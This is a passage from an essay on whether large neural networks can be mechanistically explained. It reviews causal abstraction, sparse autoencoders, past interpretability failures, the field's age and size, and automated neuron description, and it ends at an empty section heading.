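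They could learn more from the score. On the input 1, 0, the pair's score is 1. Pasting in neuron 3's activation from the input 1, 1 raises the score to 2. The counting reading predicts this change exactly, while the "A or B" reading gives no reason to expect it, since "A or B" is true for both inputs. Here the finer measurement favours the counting explanation. But if the rest of the network used only the true-or-false answer, the distinction would not affect what the network did.

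Some non-uniqueness comes from loose definitions. Wang and colleagues judged their GPT-2 circuit by whether it was faithful, complete and minimal. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that, under the formal versions of these criteria, a circuit can meet all three and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets all three. Removing parts from some incomplete circuits makes them complete. Better definitions could fix problems like these.

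None of this counts against premise (1), that an understandable account exists. These networks have many such accounts, and the difficulty is knowing which one to believe.

### When the mapping does the work

A more serious version of the problem affects causal abstraction, a formal theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Researchers pair each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network. They then change both in the same way and check whether the algorithm and the network still match.

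*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and answers "yes" if both checks have the same result. In the matching network, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero only when the first two inputs are equal, so researchers can pair them with the algorithm's first check. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the checks disagree and the answer is "no". Replacing the activations of those two neurons with their activations on the input 1, 1, 1, 1 should change the answer to "yes", and it does.

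In most networks, a variable is probably spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible mapping to rewrite a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, swap some of those numbers between inputs, and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search trains the mapping so that the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The mapping is usually linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

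Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, any algorithm that gives the right answers can match any network that also gives them. The theorem requires that there be no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text. Different inputs must always produce different activations, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible answer. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue these conditions are reasonable for real networks.

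Linear mappings might find no running total in the earlier network, which finds the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by multiplication. But an unrestricted mapping can label the activations for n = 4 as a running total of 6. If researchers replace the 6 with 0, the algorithm predicts an answer of 4, and the mapping can supply whatever activations make the network output 4. The network then passes the test without ever keeping a running total, because the mapping carries out the algorithm instead.

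Sutter and colleagues also tested such mappings in practice by measuring how often a network gave the answer that the algorithm predicted after a swap. One task resembled Geiger's example, but with four numbers in place of each input. A small trained network solved it more than 99% of the time. With linear mappings, the match with the expected algorithms became much worse in the third layer, which could suggest that the network handles the relevant variables earlier. That apparent finding disappeared with nonlinear mappings, which gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex mapping achieved a match of over 80%.

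Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues had studied, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Nonlinear mappings nevertheless matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex mapping gave a nearly perfect match from the start.

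In one of their tests, however, an algorithm that merely copied the first input before computing the answer matched the small network only about half the time, whichever mapping they used. They suspect that the mapping was not powerful enough, so a perfect mapping can exist without being easy to find.

The theorem leaves premise (1) true but nearly trivial. If unrestricted mappings count, every network that meets the theorem's conditions has an understandable account, because any readable algorithm that gives the right answers qualifies. Optimists therefore need a stricter standard and must show that large networks have accounts that meet it.

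### Restricting the mapping and testing it on new inputs

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before researchers began to interpret neural networks. As Geiger and colleagues explain, an early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states so that changes in one match changes in the other. Critics argued that this condition was far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers proposed a stricter theory that also required the system to have suitable parts with matching causal relations. Causal abstraction continues that approach, so the natural response to Sutter's theorem is to make the requirements stricter again.

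One way is to allow only linear mappings. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, these came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. This makes linear mappings look more trustworthy, but they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Linear mappings could also miss things that networks represent nonlinearly. Evidence for such representations is growing, and one study found the days of the week arranged in a circle.

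Linear mappings can also produce false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that has learned to follow a singular subject with "is" and a plural one with "are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but give it no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the rest of the model. Suppose this gender neuron is −1 for "The man next to the counter" and 1 for "The woman next to the counter". Another direction controls the verb, with negative values for singular subjects and positive values for plural ones. Its value is −0.5 for both sentences.

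| | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man…" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman…" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "The man…" with the sum from "The woman…" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A linear mapping can rewrite gender and number as their sum and difference. If researchers paste the sum from the second sentence into the first, then convert back to gender and number, the value for number becomes positive and the model predicts "are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, which is false. Sutter, Yao and their colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found real examples in pretrained language models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear mappings.

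Researchers could add further restrictions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a perfect match doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented. A stricter form of causal abstraction gives each variable its own block of the network. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using theories of grammar to decide in advance which mappings to allow. Such a theory would presumably rule out a link between a subject's gender and a plural verb in English. It would help less if a model had learned something linguists don't know about.

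Another response is to require the mapping to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it relies on perfect information about the network and its inputs. When they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names, it failed on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the most promising routes to a solution.

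This is probably the strongest reply, but its strength depends on how new the inputs are. The mappings that matched untrained models also worked on sentences that were not in the mappings' training data, as long as the names were familiar. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm matches that copy equally well, the match is no evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

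### Accepting several explanations

A network may also have more than one correct explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption of "the One True Decomposition". Biologists can explain an organism in terms of its organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and the result of channels opening and closing in its membrane in another. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide up a network depends on the purpose, and they would judge each way by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control.

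For example, when researchers give an SAE a longer list of directions, one broad feature may split into several narrower ones. This looks like a failure if the network has a single true list of features, but it is less worrying if the broad and narrow features can both be accurate, like maps of a country and one of its cities.

Pluralism works well for explanations at different levels, or for parts that work side by side, as in the XOR network, but it can't reconcile explanations that contradict each other about the same part. A network that sums numbers by multiplying does not also keep a running total just because a mapping can make it appear to. If two such explanations agree on every input and intervention anyone cares about, it may not matter which one people use. If they disagree on some input, a single test could decide between them, but researchers first have to find that input, and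 in the worst case that search is intractable too.

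## Time: whether past failures show a young field or a hopeless one

The hardness results don't show whether trained networks are as hard to explain as the worst cases, so they don't settle why nobody has yet explained a large one. According to premise (3), the reason is a shortage of time, people and ideas. Whether the field has had too little time depends on when it began and whether its methods have been improving or just changing.

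### When the field began

Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that companies and research institutes had put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability over the past decade and a half, with "roughly nonexistent" returns. Pope had written in 2021 that the field had made impressive progress despite putting almost no effort into making leading models interpretable.

These claims conflict less than they seem to because they cover different research. Hendrycks and Hiscott count attempts to explain networks that developers trained purely for performance. Pope was also thinking of changes to training itself, such as a penalty that encourages small, sparsely connected circuits. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, an example of this second kind of work, appeared only in 2025.

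The starting date also depends on how the field is defined. Barez and colleagues trace its roots to 1986, when Hinton showed that neurons could learn to encode interpretable features. They date modern efforts to about 2014, when researchers began to visualise what image-recognition networks had learned. The programme of tracing circuits began in 2020, and work on circuits in language models followed a couple of years later.

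Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, counted papers in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. Papers on interpretable machine learning rose from four in 2014 to 960 in 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found only isolated papers between 2010 and 2022, and 23 in 2024. The second count is too low, because many researchers in the field publish on blogs and forums or don't use the term. Still, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described mechanistic interpretability as a small but quickly growing field. So the effort to work out networks' algorithms has had only a few years of serious attention, although the broader effort to interpret networks is more than a decade old.

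Pope worried that people would use the supposed opacity of neural networks as an excuse not to study them. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability because of its record. If they are wrong, following their advice would produce fewer results, which would look like further evidence that they were right.

### Images that looked like explanations

The oldest method on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list is feature visualisation. Researchers start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the activation of one unit in an image-recognition network. If the final image is full of feathers, the unit presumably detects feathers.

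In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the synthetic images produced by feature visualization help people predict what activates part of a network. They showed participants reference images for that part, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants who saw synthetic images chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those who saw ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part chose correctly 92% of the time and answered faster, although the researchers had included these photographs only as a simple baseline. The researchers had also made the task easy by choosing new photographs with very high or very low activations, so 82% is close to the best the method could do.

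The images can also be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built a six-unit circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. Its final unit responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising that unit produces a doughnut. With a small change, they could make the visualisation show the Mona Lisa instead. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer of a network lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

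Few people would sabotage a network this way, so the researchers also examined ordinary networks. They found that synthetic images and photographs of the same kind of object mostly activate different units, which casts doubt on whether the synthetic images explain how a network handles photographs. They also proved that the method is guaranteed to be reliable only if people already know a lot about the network.

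Pope had suggested that larger networks might be easier to interpret, in which case time alone would help. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested this with human participants. Individual units did not become easier to understand with larger models, larger datasets, or newer architectures and training methods.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network's decision. The simplest kind measures how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. A map that shows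 what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network. But the simplest kind of map and GradCAM passed both tests. Hendrycks and Hiscott present this work as evidence against saliency maps in general, which is a broader claim than the results support.

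*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Saliency maps also show only which parts of an input matter, not how the network uses them, so their failures are weak evidence about whether anyone can find the network's algorithm.

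### Neurons in BERT and a circuit in Chinchilla

Research on language models led to a similar disappointment. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

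To find out how common this was, two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. The table shows how often both saw a pattern.

| How the researchers chose the sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The BERT neurons were no more meaningful than random directions, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't represent what they have in common.

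The researchers concluded that others should test their own interpretations on several collections of text, not that BERT has no meaningful directions. Certain words became steadily more or less common along some directions, which suggests a broader concept. The "neurons" they studied were the 768 numbers in BERT's final representation of a token that stands for the whole sentence, so the result doesn't directly concern neurons inside an MLP.

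Two years later, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to trace a circuit in a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). They wanted to know how the model, when answering multiple-choice questions, gets from the right answer to the right letter. A 7-billion-parameter version showed little sign of this skill. It chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the full model did so 68% of the time.

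Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the right letter's score. When they pasted the activations of these 45 parts from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's right letter. The most interesting heads attend to the right label among A, B, C and D and copy it to the output. They can choose between the labels using only three dimensions of their queries and keys.

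The researchers guessed that those three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "third item". If so, the explanation should still work with different labels. With random capital letters as labels, the explanation recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute little. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that performance declined when the format changed "just slightly", but changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made no significant difference.

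Nanda, a co-author, called the project a "many month manual slog", which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about its practicality. But he also reported that nothing fundamental broke at the larger scale, and he guessed that circuits are about equally messy in models of every size. If he is right, a lack of time accounts for only part of the difficulty. Faster methods would shorten the search for the parts that matter, but researchers would still have to work out what those parts represent. Lieberum and colleagues say the field has made comparatively slow progress on that.

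### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders raised the greatest hopes because they seemed to address that second problem. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study suggested that researchers could replace confusing neurons with a list of readable features. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. The work required a lot of data, even for a small model. Anthropic reports that its training data for the 2023 study of a single-layer model came to 100 billion data points and filled 100 terabytes.

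In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a practical test comparing SAEs with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations whose weights come from labelled examples. The task was to detect requests for help with something harmful, even when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals. The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

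The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, scoring about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had expected it to do better than the SAEs on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, because a probe can use any accidental pattern in its training data, while a detector built from a few clear concepts should ignore most of them. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

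Part of the problem was that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. In that study, SAEs beat other methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

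Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for their result. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would capture it poorly. Or the SAEs might have missed some concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. They wrote that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". They cut back their basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool and still considered further work on them worthwhile.

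Evidence from 2026 has clarified the problem but not settled it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This is possible because wrong directions can still combine to give nearly the right total. Similarly, someone can reach any point on a map by moving along north–south and east–west lines, or by moving along the diagonals.

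*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, which had either their directions or their pattern of active features restricted to random values. On real language models, the partly random SAEs did almost as well.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
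| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The researchers concluded that the usual measures can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which is a weaker claim than saying it has learned none.

SAEs also learn different features when researchers repeat the training. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, although common and clear ones tend to reappear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features. Another problem is absorption, where a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Anyone who relied on the first feature would miss that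 word.

Later SAE designs have fixed some faults. The penalty in early SAEs made features look weaker than they were, and newer versions avoid this by estimating separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is. But Barez and colleagues note that better scores for accuracy and sparsity don't reliably make SAEs more useful. They recommend treating SAE features as one approximate way to divide up a model's activations, not as the model's true parts. Transcoders, which Anthropic uses for circuit tracing, have similar limits. In an 18-layer model, replacing every MLP with a cross-layer transcoder changed the most likely next word on about half of the prompts.

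As of 2026, SAEs are useful for exploring data and suggesting hypotheses, but they have not produced the dependable list of features that researchers hoped for. Some researchers now argue that the list was unnecessary because individual neurons were readable all along.

### Did the failures teach anything?

Some of the failures were alike. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked just as convincing on random networks as on trained ones. In 2021, random directions in BERT seemed as meaningful as neurons, and in 2026 partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones. Each time, researchers had been impressed by results they could have got from something that had learned little or nothing. Simple alternatives also did better twice, when photographs beat synthetic images and when linear probes beat SAEs. This repetition is the best evidence for Hendrycks and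 Hiscott's complaint that new findings cause excitement and then don't last.

Geirhos and colleagues see a more hopeful pattern, in which someone introduces a method, others expose its faults, and the conflict leads to a better method, which starts the cycle again. This counts as progress only if the new method avoids the old one's mistake, as some have. The BERT study recommended testing interpretations on different kinds of text. Lieberum and colleagues tested theirs on altered prompts and found that their explanation was incomplete. They also applied methods used to study the GPT-2 circuit to a model over 500 times as large, and those methods still found the parts that mattered.

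Researchers also dispute some of the criticisms. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that distributed alignment search, which matches an algorithm's variables to a network's activations, could create another kind of interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even sound explanations could count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, but they credited their critics with pushing the field forward.

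The field's tests have improved more clearly than its tools. Researchers now have good ways to expose bad explanations, which should save them years of work on wrong ideas, but that doesn't show that a better tool exists. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list also omits successes on small networks, such as those trained on modular addition, where researchers still accept the circles that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023.

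### How much should ten years of failure count?

Suppose that a full account of large models is as likely to be possible as not. If it is possible, suppose researchers will find it within thirty years, with success equally likely at any time in that period. Now imagine 60 research fields in this position. Thirty have a reachable goal, and ten of those reach it each decade. After ten years, 50 fields have not succeeded, and 20 of those, or 40%, have a reachable goal. Ten years of failure have therefore lowered the probability that the goal is reachable only modestly, from 50% to 40%.

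In general, if p is the initial probability, T the number of years within which success must come, and t the number of years that have passed without it:

new probability = p × (1 − t/T) ÷ [p × (1 − t/T) + 1 − p]

The table shows how the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Initial probability | Success must come within | Years without success | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 5 | 45% |
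| 50% | 30 years | 10 | 40% |
| 50% | 30 years | 15 | 33% |
| 50% | 15 years | 10 | 25% |
| 50% | 100 years | 10 | 47% |
| 80% | 30 years | 10 | 73% |
| 20% | 30 years | 10 | 14% |

The disagreement about when the field began matters only moderately. Someone who starts counting in 2020 or 2021 gets about 45%, while someone who counts a decade and a half gets 33%. How quickly people expected success matters more. A decade of failure counts heavily against success for someone who thought the problem would take fifteen years at most, but hardly at all for someone who allowed a century. People's initial views matter most, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree on the whole record and still reach very different estimates.

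The chance of success may also depend on the amount of work done rather than the number of years. If the work done each year grows steadily from zero, the first ten of the thirty years contain only a ninth of the total, so ten years without success lower the probability from 50% to just 47%. This is the strongest version of the argument that the field is young, but it assumes that future work will be as productive as the work so far.

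Success in the near future can become more likely even as the goal becomes less likely to be possible. At the start, ten of the 60 fields would succeed within a decade, or 17%. After ten years, ten of the remaining 50 would succeed in the next decade, or 20%. The chance rises only because of the thirty-year deadline. If each field with a possible goal had a one-in-thirty chance of success every year, with no deadline, the chance of success in the coming decade would fall from 14% to 12%.

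The calculation also uses only the lack of complete success as evidence. Researchers have found real mechanisms in large models, which is probably more likely if a full account is possible. If those findings are one and a half times as likely in that case, the probability rises from 40% back to 50%. But researchers have also repeatedly mistaken random results for meaningful ones, which might be more likely if the goal is hopeless. If that evidence alone were one and a half times as likely in a hopeless field, the probability would fall from 40% to 31%. Nobody has measured these ratios, but even a modest judgement about what the failures mean changes the probability about as much as the whole decade does.

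## People: whether more researchers or AI agents would close the gap

Ten years without success mean less if only a few people were trying. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team estimated that mechanistic interpretability had "perhaps 50 full time positions", 17 of them on its own team. The team had hired ten people during 2023, so if all ten stayed, at most seven of the 17 had been there before 2023.

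The estimate is a guess from a post about job openings. It leaves out doctoral students, academics who work on the subject part-time, and unpaid researchers who publish on forums.

Even so, the total amount of work is small. Fifty full-time posts in each of the four years before the estimate would add up to 200 person-years, and 50 is probably too high for the early years. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, up from about 300 in 2021, and 3,000 people do 200 person-years of work in 24 days. The Society for Neuroscience has tens of thousands of members, and 30,000 of them working full-time would do the same amount in about two and a half days.

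These comparisons are loose, because many OpenAI employees do no research and many neuroscientists study cells or diseases, not how the brain computes. But no plausible correction would close a gap that large. More researchers wouldn't guarantee success, either. Despite the size of neuroscience, nobody has a complete mechanistic account of a human brain, although neuroscientists, unlike interpretability researchers, can't read and overwrite every neuron they study.

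Figures for later years are rougher. In 2025, a researcher used organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to estimate that technical AI safety as a whole had about 600 full-time posts and that the total was growing by 21% a year. Interpretability was among the three largest branches in that estimate. If mechanistic interpretability has grown at the same rate since April 2024, it has about 80 posts at the end of 2026, or about 320 if it has doubled every year.

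Money has arrived faster. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025. At half a million dollars per researcher per year, that would pay for 100 researcher-years of work, although Goodfire also sells its methods to other companies. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work at Goodfire.

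But a larger field doesn't necessarily have more people working towards a full account of a network. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team has similarly moved from working mainly towards full understanding to prioritizing research that should help AI safety within about 18 months. The number of people pursuing full understanding may therefore have fallen while the field grew.

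All this supports one part of premise (3), that the field has had few people. Whether having few people is why the field hasn't succeeded depends on what additional people would do.

### Work that people can share out

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. If describing each one took five minutes, one person would need about 20 working years to describe them all, but 100 people could finish in ten weeks. The work divides easily because no description has to wait for another. Researchers can divide up replications and tests on new prompts the same way. Tracing circuits is slower, and Anthropic's researchers have called it labour-intensive, but different people can trace different circuits.

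Extra people help little with choosing the right units. If SAE features are the wrong units, 100 people can describe them 100 times faster, but they will still be describing the wrong things. Extra people also help little when researchers haven't agreed on what a successful explanation is. ARC's 432-parameter network has only 16 hidden neurons, hardly enough to divide among a large team.

Suppose a full account of a model needs ten years of work that teams can divide among themselves and two years of work that they can't. One team would take 12 years, ten teams would take three, and 100 teams would take 2.1. Adding more teams could never bring the time below two years.

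Optimists can reply that more people means more attempts at the hard part. Anthropic's interpretability engineers say that many research ideas don't work out, so the number of attempts matters. If each team had a 2% chance per year of finding better units, ten teams together would have an 18% chance and 100 teams an 87% chance. This assumes the teams try different things. If most of them adopt the same method, as many did with SAEs, 100 teams may make only a handful of distinct attempts.

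### How a language model describes a neuron

AI models can already do much of the work that people can share out. In 2023, OpenAI researchers, including Cammarata and Gao, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
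2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some other text, and guesses the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers call this simulation.
3. A program compares the guesses with the real activations. The score is their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth.

Here is how two descriptions of an imaginary neuron would do on one short sentence.

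| | The | baker | sold | warm | bread | Monday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | |
| Guess from "baking" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Guess from "people's jobs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

No person has to judge the descriptions, so the method can run on any number of neurons. Most of the 2023 descriptions scored poorly, and the cause might have been the neurons, the describer or the simulator.

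Transluce, a non-profit research lab, improved the method in 2024. It trained smaller models to do the describing and simulating, generated several descriptions of each neuron, and kept the one with the best score. It then published descriptions for every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, describing positive and negative activations separately.

A high score shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Huang, Potts and others found that some machine-written descriptions were wrong about when the neuron was active and some were wrong about its effects.

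Computers can also find which neurons to look at. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic method for tracing circuits of MLP neurons. It found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features did, so researchers can skip the compute-intensive step of training an SAE.

*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs even less computation. It measures how far each neuron pushes in the same direction as its layer's total output, and favours neurons that do so consistently across a whole subject such as mathematics. Suppose one neuron contributes 2 on each of four prompts, and another contributes 0, 0, 0 and 10. The second has the higher average, but the method gives it a score of zero and the first a score of about 0.8. Scoring takes roughly a hundredth of the computation of methods that measure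 how small changes in each activation would affect the answer. Suppressing the chosen neurons reduced the models' ability mainly in the target subject, but the method doesn't show what those neurons compute.

### Ten million prompts

In most studies of circuits, a person first chooses a task. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, let a computer find groups of neurons without telling it what the groups might be for. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and followed four steps:

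1. Score every neuron at the last token of each prompt. The score is the neuron's activation multiplied by the effect that a small change in it would have on the log-probability of the model's preferred next word, ignoring the sign. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link neurons that make the top five together more often than chance would explain. If two neurons each do so on 1% of prompts, they should coincide about 1,000 times by luck. The researchers' threshold would require roughly 1,250.
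3. Sort the linked neurons into densely connected groups, or "communities", with a standard algorithm called Leiden. Do this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which made the top five on more than a fifth of prompts.
4. Test each group by ablation on another ten million prompts.

A group of neurons has to pass three tests on a prompt. Ablating the group must change the model's prediction a lot. Ablating all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except the always-on ones, must change the prediction very little. Ablating the group together with those other neurons must change the prediction a lot, because otherwise the group might pass the second test only because those layers hardly affect the prediction.

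Shilov and colleagues measure change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, a shift to 80% and 20% produces a divergence of 0.04, and a shift to 10% and 90% produces 1.76. They count 0.7 or more as a large change and 0.2 or less as a small one.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word is "essential", at 75%. Without the six neurons, the most likely word is "crucial". The researchers tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an".

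| Change to the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Ablate the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Ablate all 86,016 neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| Ablate all except the four always-on neurons and the six | 0.053 |
| Ablate six random neurons | Mostly near 0 |

Ablating the six does more damage than ablating nearly everything, perhaps because the neurons that remain then push the model towards the wrong words.

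Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference on prompts where the group passed the tests, with only the group and the always-on neurons left in those layers. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, produced most of the group's effect when it was the only one left, but the other five could replace it. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

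The computer found thousands of other groups. Eight neurons help with addition, and 42 help with multiplication and division. Without those 42, the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. Lieberum and colleagues' analysis of one skill in Chinchilla took many months, so the new method saves a lot of labour, although its analysis is less deep.

Shilov and colleagues report that their groups explain 10.3% of the test prompts. They count a prompt as explained if a group accounts for the MLP neurons' contribution in at least one of the model's layers, so the result doesn't mean that they understand a tenth of the model. The share of prompts explained in twelve or more layers is 3.3%. Groups with shuffled members explained 3% of prompts in at least one layer, so chance could produce nearly a third of the 10.3%.

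Most of the groups also do simple things. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, sorted the groups from one of the six settings into types. The largest type was common phrases such as "make up", with 42% of groups. Retrieving information and calculating accounted for only 3% of the explained prompts, which is at most about one in 600 of all the prompts tested. The researchers warn that the model's labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

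The method could miss a great deal. It examines only the last token, so it can't find neurons that read a number early in a prompt and pass it on to other neurons. At any one setting, it puts each neuron in a single group, even if the neuron has several functions. It also works best on common behaviours, but rare ones may matter more for safety. Some of these faults look fixable with more labour, and Shilov and colleagues say their coverage is not an upper limit. They do not explain how the neurons in most groups work together, which a mechanistic explanation has to describe.

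### Whether agents can supply new methods

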